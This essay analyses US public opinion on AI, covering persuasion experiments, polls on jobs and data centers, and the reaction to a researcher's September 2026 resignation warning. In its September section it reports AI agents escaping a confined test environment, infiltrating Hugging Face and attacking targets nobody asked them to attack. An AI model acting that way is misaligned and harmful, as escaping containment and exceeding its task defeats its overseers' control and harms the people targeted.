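Hoes and Gilardi reported no follow-up measurement, and the Harvard audience gave its final answers that same evening. The best evidence on how long persuasion lasts comes from studies of other topics. In *The Long-lasting Effects of Newspaper Op-Eds on Public Opinion*, Coppock, Ekins and Kirby (2018) had 3,571 online workers read either one of five real opinion articles or nothing, and questioned them immediately, after 10 days and after 30 days. The articles took libertarian positions on Amtrak, climate change, a flat tax, veterans' health care and Wall Street.

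*Errata On Coppock, Ekins and Kirby (2018)* gives a large immediate effect, with a corrected average of 0.52 standard deviations. This means that if half of the people who read nothing agreed with an author, about 70% of those who read the article did. About half of the effect was gone after 10 days, but it had hardly shrunk further by day 30.

Coppock and colleagues think an article brings certain thoughts to mind, an effect that fades within days, and gives readers new information, which lasts. Zaller's model of survey answers would predict the first effect. If Coppock and colleagues are right, the effect of a warning about AI should last longer when it tells people something they didn't know, and another interview repeating a familiar fear should have only a brief effect.

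Of the five articles, the one questioning alarm about climate change had the smallest effect, perhaps because readers already had firm views on the subject. If so, warnings about AI should become less persuasive as people form their own opinions. Republicans and Democrats both moved toward the positions in the articles, but one of the clearest gaps between them was over the flat tax. Senator Rand Paul, a Republican and the only politician among the authors, wrote that article. The gap may have had little to do with his name, though, because taxes divide the parties anyway.

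Coppock and colleagues repeated the experiment, without the climate article, on 2,181 journalists, congressional staff, academics, financiers and other professionals. The average effect was 0.28 standard deviations, about half as large as among the public, and it faded in a similar way. Elites can apparently be persuaded, but less easily than the public. But only about 7% of the people on the researchers' contact list took part, and people willing to read an article for a stranger may also be unusually willing to consider its argument.

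### Why a real warning has a smaller effect

All of these experiments used forced exposure, meaning that people saw the message because researchers showed it to them. This overstates how much a real statement changes national opinion, since many people never see it. Coppock and colleagues calculated that even a very successful op-ed reaches about 0.2% of American adults. Even if 10% of those readers change their minds, national opinion moves by only 0.02 percentage points.

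The head of an AI laboratory speaking on the evening news reaches far more people than an op-ed does. The table uses the same arithmetic to show how many such appearances it would take to shift opinion. It assumes that a warning persuades 10% of the people who take it in, and that half of the effect remains a month later.

| Share of adults who take in the warning | First change in national opinion | Change left after a month |
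|---|---|---|
| 0.2% | 0.02 points | 0.01 points |
| 10% | 1 point | 0.5 points |
| 44% | 4.4 points | 2.2 points |
| 88% | 8.8 points | 4.4 points |

Two ordinary polls of 1,000 people can detect a 4.4-point change in opinion. To produce that change, 44% of adults would have to take in the warning as thoroughly as a paid participant does. For the change to still be detectable a month later, 88% would. The online workers spent two to four minutes on each op-ed, while most people who come across a warning about AI probably give it a few seconds. Few seem to look for more information. Trippenbach and colleagues found that Google searches for "AI extinction" peaked when the extinction statement came out in May 2023, but from a very low base.

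The people who do pay attention also differ from everyone else. Some, like the Harvard audience, are already worried, so a warning can change fewer minds among them than a random sample would suggest.

Outside an experiment, opponents reply to warnings about AI. Another executive may call a warning a marketing trick the same afternoon, or a politician may call it a hoax. How much these replies matter is unclear. In YouGov's 2023 experiment with the pause letter, adding the critics' case hardly changed support for a pause. But those critics weren't party leaders, and a reply from a leader whom the reader supports should weaken the warning's effect more.

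Experiments can also understate the power of prominent voices. Participants read a text once, while a real warning can lead the news for days and come up in conversation. The control group in Hoes and Gilardi's 2024 experiment read no headlines, but many of its members must already have heard the warnings of 2023, so the comparison measures only the effect of one more warning.

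## Jobs, electricity and data centers in 2026

Between the spring of 2025 and August 2026, Americans became more pessimistic about AI and jobs, and far more hostile to data centers. Many of these changes were much larger than the effects in the message experiments, and they didn't start with any single letter or speech. This period is the best evidence for the ambient-conditions account, because young people were looking for work and households were paying rising electricity bills regardless of what prominent people said. General concern about AI didn't rise after the book and the superintelligence statement of autumn 2025.

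### Young adults changed their minds most

The share of Americans who think AI does more harm than good fell from 40% in 2023 to 31% in 2025, then rose to 39% in 2026, according to Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026), which reports a survey series run with Bentley University. The latest rise therefore returned opinion to about where it was in 2023. Conditions that only got worse can't explain this pattern, because they would have raised the figure in 2025 too.

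The 2026 figures for adults under 30 were new highs. The table also includes Quinnipiac University's (2026) question to employed people about how concerned they were that AI might make their own job obsolete.

| View | Who answered | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI does more harm than good (Gallup) | Under 30 | 30% | 27% | 36% | 47% |
| More concerned than excited about AI (McClain and Park) | Under 30 | 42% | 39% | 47% | 55% |
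| More concerned than excited about AI (McClain and Park) | 50 to 64 | 59% | 56% | 52% | 47% |
| Concerned that AI may make their job obsolete (Quinnipiac University) | Employed adults | 24% | not asked | 21% | 30% |

Concern among all adults has hardly changed since 2023 because it rose by 13 points among people under 30 and fell by 12 among those aged 50 to 64. A warning on the national news would have to have opposite effects on the two groups to produce that pattern. A shortage of entry-level jobs could explain at least the rise among young adults.

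Young adults' expectations fit that explanation. In the Bentley-Gallup survey, the share of under-30s who thought AI would reduce the number of US jobs over the next ten years rose from 62% to 75% in one year, while the share expecting more jobs fell from 14% to 5%. But expecting job losses doesn't always make people more worried about AI. McClain and Park found that 72% of people aged 50 to 64 expected fewer jobs in 2026, up from 69% in 2024, even though their general concern had fallen. People close to retirement may think the losses will mostly affect others.

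Workers' concern about their own jobs has risen, but modestly. Quinnipiac University interviewed 800 employed people in 2026. If its earlier polls were about as large, chance alone could produce a difference of around 5 points. The 9-point rise since 2025 is well above that, but the 6-point rise since 2023 is barely above it.

### Fear of job losses and experience of them

If people's fears about jobs came from experience, they should be strongest where AI is already changing the work. The Quinnipiac University Poll of March 2026 partly supports this. Among white-collar workers, 49% used AI in their jobs and 32% were concerned that it might make those jobs obsolete, compared with 18% and 22% of blue-collar workers. But 71% of white-collar workers and 73% of blue-collar workers expected AI to reduce job opportunities in the country. Exposure to AI at work seems to affect people's fears for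 their own jobs much more than their predictions for everyone.

The contrast is greatest for Gen Z, which the poll defines as people born from 1997 to 2008. In this group, 81% expected fewer job opportunities, but only 26% of those with a job were concerned about losing it to AI. The 26% figure probably understates how threatened young people feel, because the question excluded students and unemployed graduates, who would suffer most if companies stopped hiring beginners.

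Other answers suggest that people became more pessimistic about AI without feeling more affected by it. Between April 2025 and March 2026, the share of adults expecting AI to reduce job opportunities rose from 56% to 70%, and the share expecting more harm than good in their own daily lives rose from 44% to 55%. In both polls, 21% said AI currently affected their daily lives a lot.

More people were using AI, though. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) reports that the share of adults who use chatbots rose from 33% in 2024 to 49% in February 2026, although the question changed slightly. Frequent users were less negative about AI than non-users. In the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Opposition to Local Data Centers Rises Sharply, Annenberg Survey Finds* (2026), 54% of people who hadn't used AI in the past month expected it to have a negative impact on the country,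 compared with 29% of those who had used it many times or almost every day. The gap remained after accounting for age, party, education and income. People who like AI probably use it more, so this doesn't prove that using a chatbot reassures anyone. But it makes personal use a poor explanation for why opinion soured.

YouGov carried out the largest survey of these fears for Anthropic (2026), asking 51,993 Americans aged 16 and over in November and December 2025 which of 20 possible harms worried them and how much. Job loss came first, with 64% at least somewhat worried, followed by people losing the ability to think for themselves, at 56%. A rogue AI destroying civilization came last, at 27%, according to The Decoder's *Over half of Americans fear losing both their jobs*.

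Anthropic's results on exposure are mixed. People with postgraduate degrees, whose work overlaps more with what AI can do, were nearly 10 points more likely to worry about job loss than people with a high school education or less. But 54% of people who used AI at work every day were worried, compared with 70% of people who didn't use it at all. Job loss was the top fear in every state, ranging from 57% in Mississippi to 71% in Iowa, and part of that range is sampling error. If the fear came mainly from local layoffs, it would probably vary more from place to place.

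This was the survey's first wave, so it can't show whether any of these fears had grown. Anthropic sells AI, so it also has a commercial interest in how the public ranks the technology's dangers.

None of these surveys compares workers whose employers have cut jobs because of AI with workers whose employers haven't, so they can't show directly whether concern follows actual job losses. The best clue is that people are much more worried about the job market than about their own jobs, which suggests that most of them learned of the danger from the news or from other people. Those other people may have lost jobs or struggled to find work themselves. For example, a parent could start worrying because their daughter has sent out 200 applications since graduating.

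### How opposition to data centers grew

Opinion on data centers changed faster than any of this. In March 2025, 65% of registered voters supported building them across the United States and 14% opposed it, according to Change Research's *Opposition to Data Centers Has Grown Sharply Since 2025* (2026). By April 2026, about 36% supported it and 53% opposed it.

Several other pollsters have repeated a question about data centers near people's homes. TechSpot's *71% of Americans now oppose data centers near their homes* (2026) and NationofChange's *Three-quarters of Americans would oppose a data center near their home* (2026) report results from Heatmap Pro. BTW Media reports a series that Public First ran for Politico.

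| Poll | Where the data center would be | Share opposed |
|---|---|---|
| Change Research | In the local area | 26% (March 2025), 52% (December 2025), 65% (April 2026) |
| Heatmap Pro | Near home | 42% (August 2025), 51% (early 2026), 71% (May 2026), 75% (August 2026) |
| Public First for Politico | Within three miles | 28% (January 2026), 41% (July 2026) |
| Annenberg Public Policy Center | In the local area | 49% (February–March 2026), 61% (June–July 2026) |

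The latest figures for opposition range from 41% to 75%, partly because more people took neither side in some polls. In Public First's July poll, 35% neither supported nor opposed a nearby data center. But opposition rose by at least 12 points in every poll series, so the increase isn't in doubt.

When opinion changed is much less clear. Change Research's figures show most of the rise in 2025, while Heatmap Pro's show most of it in the spring of 2026. Salata Institute's *On data centers, local vibes matter more than electricity prices* (2026) describes a YouGov survey of 1,000 Americans in November 2025 that still found opinion almost perfectly balanced, with an average of 0.51 on a scale from 0 (strong opposition) to 1 (strong support). Because these sources disagree so much about the timing, nobody can match the change to a particular speech.

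### Whether residents or politicians started it

The earliest evidence suggests that concern about data centers started with residents. In Change Research's first poll, most voters had heard little or nothing about data centers coming to their area. Those who commented mostly mentioned strain on the local power grid and water supply, and several named projects near them. One woman in Memphis, where Elon Musk was building a supercomputer, wrote that it had been "a hot topic here for the last several months". Change Research didn't ask where residents got their arguments, so they may have picked them up from the news or from national campaign groups.

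The disputes then multiplied. *Tech companies dealing with data center protests locally* (Bove, 2026) cites a count by the monitoring project Data Center Watch that opponents delayed or blocked at least 75 projects worth $130 billion in the first quarter of 2026. By June, local officials had proposed more than 120 moratoriums in 38 states, and by August more than 530 counties and towns had restricted or banned data centers. WHYY's *Opposition to data center construction is rising sharply, survey says* (2026) pictures residents booing and shouting at a hearing that month in Plymouth Township, Pennsylvania.

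The Trump administration had made building AI infrastructure a top priority, and Trump, the most prominent voice in the country, accused communities that blocked data centers of choosing poverty, according to TechRadar's *69% of Americans oppose local AI data centers in 2026 poll* (2026). Public First found that his voters' support for a data center within three miles of home still fell from 45% in January to 34% in July. This is good evidence that a president can't keep his supporters' backing on an issue they expect to affect their own neighborhood.

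Opposition still differed by party. Among people who voted for Kamala Harris in 2024, it rose from 33% to 53% over the same months, while Washington Examiner's *Democrats lead opposition to data centers* reports 33% opposition among Trump voters in July. Trump's support for data centers may have kept some Republicans from opposing them and encouraged some Democrats to do so, much as Democratic politicians seem to have put Republicans off climate science.

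Opposition could also have spread from town to town in a cascade, but that should have left it stronger in some places than in others. Gallup's *Americans Oppose AI Data Centers in Their Area* reports that 71% of Americans opposed a local data center in March 2026, with no meaningful differences by age, race, education or income, or between city and country. Either a cascade had already spread across the country by then, or people everywhere had reacted to the same news.

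### Living near a data center makes little difference

The United States has more than 3,000 working data centers and more than 1,500 in development, according to Pew Research Center's *Most new data centers in the U.S. are coming to rural areas* (2026). Pew Research Center calculated that 38% of Americans live within five miles of a working data center. It also found that people near an existing or planned one have similar views to everyone else about the effects on the environment, energy costs and local jobs, which suggests that living near one doesn't cause the opposition. Many people who live near a data center may not know it. In a poll by the advisory firm Milltown Partners, reported by Bove, only 8% said they knew for sure that one was near their home.

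This is weaker evidence against the ambient-conditions account than it seems. About 87% of working data centers are in urban areas, where many have presumably operated for years without controversy. The new projects that cause disputes are mostly rural, and only 4% of Americans live near a planned data center but not a working one. The comparison therefore mostly measures the effect of living near an existing data center, though living near a proposed one is probably what matters. Gallup's regional figures provide slight evidence of such an effect. Opposition was 76% in the Midwest and 75% in the South, where developers plan to build three-quarters of new data centers, compared with 68% in the East and 63% in the West.

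Power prices also can't directly explain a national rise of 30 points or more, because the cost falls heavily on only a few places. Bove cites a Bloomberg analysis in which wholesale electricity costs had more than doubled in neighborhoods with data centers. In most of the country, though, AI has probably affected electricity prices less than extreme weather and utilities' own spending have.

The share of opponents of data centers who cite bills also depends on how pollsters ask. When the Quinnipiac University Poll gave opponents a list of three possible reasons, 72% chose electricity costs. When Gallup let opponents answer in their own words, 15% mentioned higher utility bills, according to Pluribus News' *Data centers plunge in popularity as energy costs rise*. Opposition was only 8 points higher among people who worried about the availability and affordability of energy (73%) than among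 those who didn't (65%), while the gap for worry about the environment was 26 points.

The Salata Institute's survey helps explain this. People who thought a data center would lower electricity prices were 36 points more likely to support one than people who thought it would raise them. About half of that gap disappeared once the analysis controlled for respondents' expectations about pollution, jobs, growth and local quality of life. Quality of life was nearly three times as important as any other factor. Complaints about bills are sincere, but they seem to be part of a broader feeling that a data center would make the area a worse place to live.

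Hearing about data centers affects people's opinions of them much more than living near one. In January 2026, 67% of people who had heard a lot about data centers thought they were mostly bad for home energy costs, compared with 42% of those who had heard a little, according to Pew Research Center's *How Americans view data centers' impact in key areas* (2026). People who already disliked data centers may have read more about them, so the news may not explain the whole 25-point gap. Still, the gap suggests that most opponents got their view of data centers from what other people said.

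### Hostility to data centers is not the same as fear of AI

Miquel Vila, the lead analyst at Data Center Watch, told *Fortune* that people now fight data centers as a way of fighting AI. If that were generally true, opposition to data centers could be used to measure opinion on AI risk.

The Annenberg surveys are the best test, because they asked about both AI and data centers twice. Opposition to local data centers rose 12 points in four months, but the share expecting AI to have a negative impact on the country went from 42% to 39%, a change within the margin of error. The share who thought the government had done too little to regulate AI stayed at 68%. Heavy users of AI, who were much more optimistic about it, opposed local data centers nearly as often as people who never used it (60% and 64%).

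Change Research also asked its April 2026 question with and without mentioning AI. Nationally, 55% opposed data centers when the question mentioned AI and 51% when it didn't. For data centers close to home, the wording made almost no difference. Vila is probably right about some activists, but most people seem to object to the data centers themselves. Opposition to data centers doubled, but fear of AI did not grow nearly as fast.

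### Speakers tell people what to blame

A household can see that its electricity bill has gone up, but the bill doesn't show how much of the increase is due to a data center two counties away. A job applicant who gets no reply seldom finds out whether a chatbot is doing the job. Somebody has to connect these experiences to AI, and in both cases prominent people were doing so.

In May 2025, Dario Amodei of Anthropic told the news site Axios that AI could eliminate half of entry-level white-collar jobs within one to five years. Quinnipiac University had polled people about jobs the month before, and in its next poll on the subject the share expecting fewer job opportunities had risen 14 points. The warning was about young office workers, and young adults' views changed most. On electricity, the prominent voices were politicians. Semafor's *Data centers are wildly unpopular* describes data centers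 as a scapegoat for members of both parties as energy prices rise. So the timing and the pattern by age that seemed to favor ambient conditions as the explanation are also roughly what we would expect if prominent voices shaped opinion.

However, executives had also been warning about extinction since 2023, and rogue AI still ranked last among the fears in Anthropic's survey. If their warnings were enough to shape opinion, that fear should have ranked higher. People seem to have more readily accepted warnings that fit what they could see around them, such as graduates without jobs. On this reading, speakers offered an explanation that visible conditions made believable, and neither would have had as much effect alone.

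Neighboring areas often have different power companies but the same television stations, so their residents see the same candidates and news but pay different electricity bills. Researchers could use this to separate the effect of bills from the effect of what people see on television, by comparing the change in opinion across four kinds of place. The figures here are invented.

| | Bills rose sharply | Bills stayed flat |
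|---|---|---|
| Candidates campaigned on power bills | +20 points | +17 points |
| Nobody campaigned on them | +6 points | +3 points |

In this example, campaigning adds 14 points and higher bills add 3, so speakers would account for most of the effect. If the 17 and the 6 were swapped, bills would account for most of it. Candidates choose to campaign where voters are already angry, so the comparison between rows (campaigning) is less trustworthy than the one between columns (bills).

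An equivalent study for jobs would involve interviewing the same workers several times and comparing those whose employers then cut staff or stopped hiring with those whose employers didn't. Both groups would hear the same forecasts from executives, so if worry rose more in the first group, the difference would have to come from what happened at work. Researchers would also need to include people without jobs, whom Quinnipiac's question leaves out.

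## The insider warnings of September 2026

On September 8, 2026, Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, resigned from Anthropic and wrote on X that AI companies were "gambling with our lives". Few people outside the industry had heard of Coxon. Within five days the post had 169 million views, and the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI had called for slower AI development.

The September 2026 warnings are the closest thing yet to a natural experiment on how much prominent voices shape opinion about AI risk. They came suddenly and led the news, and pollsters had already been asking Americans about AI that year. The main flaw is that the warnings followed a summer of alarming AI incidents, which may also have shifted opinion.

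### The summer before

In July, OpenAI disclosed that its AI models had broken out of a confined test environment, connected to the internet and infiltrated Hugging Face, the site where developers store and share code and models. The models were working as agents, software that carries out tasks without constant human supervision. Dario Amodei, quoted in The Times of Israel's *Anthropic boss urges AI slowdown*, described a swarm that attacked targets nobody had asked it to attack and that were unrelated to its task. Maxwell (2026) reports in *Anthropic Researcher Says There’s 10% Chance of AI Killing ‘All Humans’* that Anthropic and Meta later acknowledged hacks by their own systems.

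People inside the industry had also been asking for a slowdown for months. Gulf News' *Anthropic boss calls for AI slowdown, Altman and Musk agree* reports that Anthropic called in early June for development to be slowed or suspended, and that Sam Altman said in late July that developers might need to slow down a little. More than 1,000 employees of AI companies, including Amodei, signed a petition asking the US government to help pace the automation of AI research. None of this got nearly as much attention as Coxon did.

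The incidents may have caused both the warnings and any rise in public fear. If a poll from late September shows more fear than one from June, the break-in is as plausible a cause as the warnings.

### From September 8 to September 13

*The Wall Street Journal* published an exclusive interview with Coxon just before 8 p.m. Eastern time on Tuesday, September 8, according to The Daily Wire. Coxon's seven posts on X followed 18 minutes later. Coxon had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic working on pretraining, the stage at which a model learns from huge amounts of data. In the posts, Coxon accused both companies of racing toward AI that can improve itself, and wrote that the people building AI earnestly believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade and that executives who sounded sensible in the press were afraid in private.

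Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on making AI behave in line with human goals, replied within hours that Coxon was correct and put the chance of AI killing all humans within the next decade at more than 10%. *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) quotes the rest of the reply, in which Hubinger said that Anthropic was trying its best but did not yet have a plan for controlling superintelligence and was "not clearly on track" to get one. Hubinger considered the risk from existing models low, but this qualification was easy to miss.

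Zeteo reports that by Wednesday night Coxon was on CNN, explaining the danger to Anderson Cooper. On Thursday, Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (2026) reported that Paul Christiano, a safety researcher long known for expecting AI to develop fairly gradually, had warned that "most people could die".

On Saturday, September 12, Amodei published an essay calling on companies to improve their models more slowly. He warned that within 6 to 12 months a swarm like the one that attacked Hugging Face might be able to take over the entire internet. *Anthropic, OpenAI CEOs call for slowdown in AI development* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that Amodei promised outside evaluators the same access as employees, that Altman agreed and promised similar access, and that Elon Musk wrote "Dario is right". The next day Amodei told CNN, "I agree with Jacob much more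 than I disagree with him", and President Trump dismissed the fears.

The executives agreed with Coxon more about the danger than about what to do. Coxon had suggested that a temporary ban on improving AI might be necessary. *I Agree With Jacob* (paddo, 2026) points out that Amodei's essay ruled out a halt to training. An American who read only the headlines would have seen a researcher, the researcher's former boss and two rival executives all saying that AI was moving dangerously fast.

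### Why this resignation spread

The first post got about half of its views in the first night and almost nine-tenths within two days. It had 86 million views by Wednesday morning (Harding, *Anthropic Researcher Claims AI Could ‘Kill Us All,’ Publicly Quits*), over 150 million by Thursday afternoon (Forlini, 2026), and 169 million on Sunday (paddo).

Earlier resignations make a useful comparison. Jan Leike left OpenAI in May 2024 with a post saying that safety had taken second place to products, and Mrinank Sharma left Anthropic in February 2026 warning that the world was in peril. *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports 6.1 million views for Leike's post and roughly 1 million for Sharma's. Similar warnings issued at different times are about as near as real life gets to rerunning the simulation by Watts and Dodds. The researcher whose post spread most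 widely was less senior than some who had given the same warning, so prior fame can't explain the difference.

Nathan Lambert, who writes the newsletter Interconnects, used the same comparison with fire as Dodds. In his account, people had been striking matches about AI risk for years, but the ground was damp. Coxon happened to come along after the Hugging Face break-in and AI's mathematical breakthroughs had dried it out. Lichtenberg also points to the backlash against data centers, which hardly existed when Leike resigned and was only beginning when Sharma did. By September, 64% of people in a Reuters/Ipsos survey said it was not a good thing to build data centers rapidly.

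The data center explanation is the weaker of the two. In the Annenberg surveys, opposition to local data centers rose sharply while expectations about AI itself hardly changed, so it isn't obvious that anger about data centers would lead people to share a post about extinction.

The July petition is also hard to explain under either account. It came after the break-in, when most of the data center backlash had already happened, and its signatories included Anthropic's co-founders and OpenAI's chief scientist. If a receptive public were enough, the petition should have spread widely. One difference is that the petition was about "deliberately pacing" AI development, while Coxon wrote about people dying and gave up a job over it. That probably mattered, but such reasons are easy to find afterward.

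paddo argues that the replies made the difference. When earlier researchers resigned, their former colleagues mostly kept quiet. This time Hubinger backed Coxon with a number, and two other Anthropic researchers called the account broadly accurate. That fits the theory of complex contagion, since the claim now came from several people. But Hubinger replied so soon that the view counts can't show whether the reply made the post popular or the post was already popular enough to draw a reply.

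The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz called the episode a preference cascade, in which people who already hold a view privately start to say it once others have. Nobody needs to change their mind. This may describe some of the staff who spoke up that week, but it doesn't describe their bosses very well, because the bosses had been giving alarming estimates in public for years. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) lists figures of 10% to 20% from Geoffrey Hinton, as high as 20% from Musk and 25% from Amodei.

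Luck may have mattered more than any of these explanations suggests. Lichtenberg cites Timur Kuran and Cass Sunstein's idea of an availability cascade, in which people find a claim more plausible the more often they encounter it, so more of them repeat it. A cascade can start from something trivial, such as which accounts happened to share a post first, and it can spread a true claim as easily as a false one. Somebody watching in August could have seen that the public was ready for a warning, but could not have predicted that Coxon's would be the one to spread.

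The news seems to have spread more by broadcast than by word of mouth. A national newspaper had the story before X did, and television followed within a day. By Sunday the post had about 1,000 views for every repost, compared with about 200 for Sharma's after two days. That suggests, though it doesn't prove, that large accounts and X's recommendations accounted for more of its reach this time than friends passing it along. Friends were talking too, and Hindustan Times' *America’s great AI freakout has begun* (2026) describes worry boiling over in offices and at dinner tables.

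If every view had come from a different American adult, the post would have reached 63% of the country's roughly 270 million adults. If it had persuaded 10% of them, the rate assumed earlier for readers who properly absorb a warning, national opinion would have moved by about 6 points, just enough for two ordinary polls to detect. The actual American audience on X was much smaller, because one person can account for several views and many users live abroad. Television reached other people, but nobody knows how many.

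### Five polls in three weeks

Public First began a survey for Politico five days after Coxon's post, and the Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) reports it. *Multiple Polls Find Most Americans Think AI is Moving Too Fast* (Hendrix, 2026) gives the wording and results of the other four polls.

| Poll | Dates and sample | Question | Answers |
|---|---|---|---|
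| Politico/Public First | September 13–15, 2,064 adults | How great is the risk that advanced AI destroys humanity? | Almost certain 17%, significant 20%, moderate 26% |
| CBS News/YouGov | September 16–18, 2,051 adults | What should US AI companies do about the speed of research and development? | Stop 12%, slow down 43%, keep the current pace 37%, speed up 7% |
| Quinnipiac University | September 24–27, 1,202 adults | Should AI companies stop or slow down "until their safety can be evaluated", keep the current pace, or move faster? | Stop 30%, slow down 47%, current pace 14%, faster 5% |
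| AP-NORC | September 24–28, 2,140 adults | Is AI technology in the US developing too fast, not fast enough, or about right? | Too fast 64%, about right 27%, not fast enough 8% |
| The Economist/YouGov | October 2–5, 1,381 registered voters | Is AI advancing too quickly or too slowly? | Too quickly 71%, about right 21%, too slowly 1%, don't know 7% |

A single poll taken after an event can't show whether opinion changed, so these numbers aren't evidence that Coxon, Hubinger and Amodei changed it.

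The polls differ on how many people wanted a slowdown. In the CBS News/YouGov poll, 55% wanted companies to stop or slow down, and eight days later Quinnipiac University found 77%. Opinion did not move 22 points in that time. Quinnipiac's question mentioned the safety of "powerful AI systems" along with slowing down, and most people favor checking that something powerful is safe. In Public First's poll, which offered a different choice, 48% thought AI was already "good enough" and wanted a pause to reduce the risks, while 31% wanted development to continue for the benefits.

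Public First's 63% figure for extinction risk includes the 26% who called the risk "moderate", which could mean a 5% chance to one person and a 40% chance to another. The 37% who called it significant or almost certain better indicates how many people were seriously alarmed. The Quinnipiac University Poll asked how concerned people were that future AI systems "could potentially threaten human survival", and 38% were very concerned and 35% somewhat concerned. The word "potentially" made it easier for people to say they were concerned.

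The warnings also hadn't persuaded most people to share Coxon and Amodei's emphasis on AI that acts by itself. After two weeks of news about rogue agents, 52% told Quinnipiac they worried more about people using AI to harm humanity, while 33% said autonomous AI agents worried them more. Still, CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* found that most Americans did worry about AI models acting on their own to harm people.

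### Questions with an earlier reading

Two questions allow a before-and-after comparison, and neither shows a jump.

The better one is Quinnipiac's question about whether AI will do more harm than good in people's day-to-day lives. In March, 55% expected more harm, and in September 53% did. HotHardware's *Majority Of Americans Say AI Does More Harm Than Good, Poll Finds* gives the March sample as 1,397 adults. The margin of error was 3.5 points in September and probably about 3.2 in March. The margin for the change is therefore about 4.7 points.

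The true change was probably somewhere between a fall of 7 points and a rise of 3. The Hugging Face break-in, the most alarming AI incident so far, also happened between the two polls. Together, the break-in and the most widely read warning therefore probably produced a rise of no more than about 3 points, unless something else was making people more hopeful at the same time. The 11-point rise between April 2025 and March 2026 happened without either of them.

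The question is an imperfect test of the warnings' effect, though, because it is about everyday life. Someone can expect AI to help with their taxes next spring and still believe it may kill everyone in 2034. Coxon and Hubinger were warning about extinction, so they could have changed opinion on that risk without changing answers to this question.

The other comparison, on the pace of AI development, is closer to the subject of Amodei's essay. In May, YouGov found that 71% of Americans thought AI was developing too fast, 27% thought the pace was about right and 2% thought it was too slow. In October, 71% again thought it was too fast.

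That exact match is partly an accident. The May answers add up to 100% with nobody unsure, while in October 7% said they didn't know. Leaving them out raises October's figure to 76% (71 ÷ 93), which would be a rise of 5 points. But the October poll sampled registered voters, who tend to be older than the general public, and in May 79% of people aged 65 and over said "too fast", compared with 64% of adults under 30. Some of those 5 points therefore come from asking an older group, so any real rise was small.

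The apparent effect of Coxon's post depends on which earlier poll is compared with October's 71%. YouGov's figure was already 71% in May, four months before the post. Fox News found in January that 59% of registered voters thought the use of AI was moving too quickly, and starting from that poll gives a 12-point rise. Either the rise happened by May, or the two pollsters' questions produce different numbers.

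*Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026), which reports another YouGov poll taken from September 18 to 21, offers some evidence on the other side. Concerns about particular dangers may well have risen while the answers on pace and daily life did not change. But to attribute such a rise to the warnings, researchers would need answers to the same question from August, after OpenAI disclosed the break-in and before Coxon resigned.

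The warnings are most likely to have affected fear of extinction, but these polls can't show whether they did. YouGov's comparison of 2023 with September 2026 covers too long a period to isolate their effect. Public First's risk scale and Quinnipiac's question about survival are similar to older questions but not identical.

Any effect is also likely to appear in salience. If Coxon's post mainly convinced people who already believed in the danger that it was time to act, polls about belief would miss its effect. Repeating The Argument's early June questions on extinction and voters' top issues would be a far better test than asking a new question about whether people are worried.

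The polls also cover only the first four weeks after the post. The last ended on October 5, when the story was still fresh and politicians were using it in the midterm campaign. In Coppock and colleagues' experiments, half of an article's effect was gone after 10 days. By that standard, the short-lived part of the reaction should have faded by the late-September polls, but only polls from November or later can show what remained after the story left the news. All five polls were also taken after Trump had replied, so none measures the effect of the warnings alone.

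### People who believe the speakers but don't trust them

Public First asked Americans why they thought AI leaders warned that the technology could kill humanity. About half said the leaders genuinely believed it. Another 26% said the warnings were marketing, meant to make AI products look powerful or important.

Trust was much lower. In the Quinnipiac University Poll, 74% of respondents had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies (45% had none at all and 29% had "not so much"), and only 3% trusted them a lot. Neither poll shows whether the September warnings changed these views.

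If about 50% of Americans think the leaders are sincere and only 24% trust them even somewhat, then at least about a quarter must think the leaders are sincere but not trust them. That is sensible, because someone who says a product might kill everyone and keeps building it gives people reason to believe the warning but not to rely on the speaker's judgment.

Low trust therefore needn't stop the warnings from alarming the public, but it does limit what the leaders can gain from that alarm. Very few people who trust the companies so little would be content to let them set their own pace. Quinnipiac found that 86% supported making AI companies meet independent safety standards, even if that slowed development.

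### Was it hype?

Critics accused the companies of exaggerating the danger for profit and activists of organizing the panic. People often treated these two accusations as one.

Anthropic was weeks away from selling shares to the public at a valuation of up to $2 trillion, according to Axios. Many people therefore saw Hubinger's post as either a terrible blunder or calculated fear marketing. The venture capitalist Chamath Palihapitiya read Amodei's essay as an argument for stopping open-source AI and concentrating power in Anthropic.

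The accusation doesn't fit Coxon well. According to Gizmodo's *AI Doomlord Jacob Coxon’s Media Tour Has Begun*, Coxon left before any Anthropic shares vested, so would gain nothing if the warning raised the company's value.

Some critics thought the speakers sincere but irresponsible. In *Please stop quantifying your AI existential risk vibes*, Gold (2026) objects to the 10% figure, arguing that most people who hear a probability from Anthropic's head of alignment science will take it for an expert estimate. Nobody has observed AI causing an extinction, and no field has a record of predicting one. The point about the number is fair, but it may overestimate how much the job title influences listeners, since Brodeur and colleagues found that attributing a message about AI to a scientist or to a journalist made almost no difference. However, their scientist was anonymous and didn't work for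 the company the warning was about.

The accusation that the warning was orchestrated rests mainly on timing. Thorne (2026), in *The Birth of a Panic*, asks how a warning from someone nobody had heard of could spread everywhere at once, and quotes the physicist Andrew Côté, who calls nearly every recent moral panic a politically funded operation. Skeptics had found that the *Journal*'s story came out 18 minutes before Coxon's posts and that three accounts focused on AI policy shared the thread within 15 minutes. Daniel Kokotajlo, another former OpenAI researcher who warns about extinction, also appeared on Joe Rogan's podcast that day.

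There was clearly some coordination. Coxon gave the interview in advance, and Lambert suspects that Coxon also told AI safety groups that morning and asked them to spread the word. As paddo says, people with something to announce normally do this, and Amodei's essay also had a coordinated launch. Lambert concludes that the publicity was opportunistic and that nobody involved, including Coxon, expected it to go so far.

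Coordination also can't explain the size of the reaction. The Future of Life Institute organized the 2023 letter and the 2025 superintelligence statement with far more famous names and more preparation, yet the 2025 statement had hardly any visible effect on polls. If campaigners knew how to get 169 million views on demand, they would have done it before.

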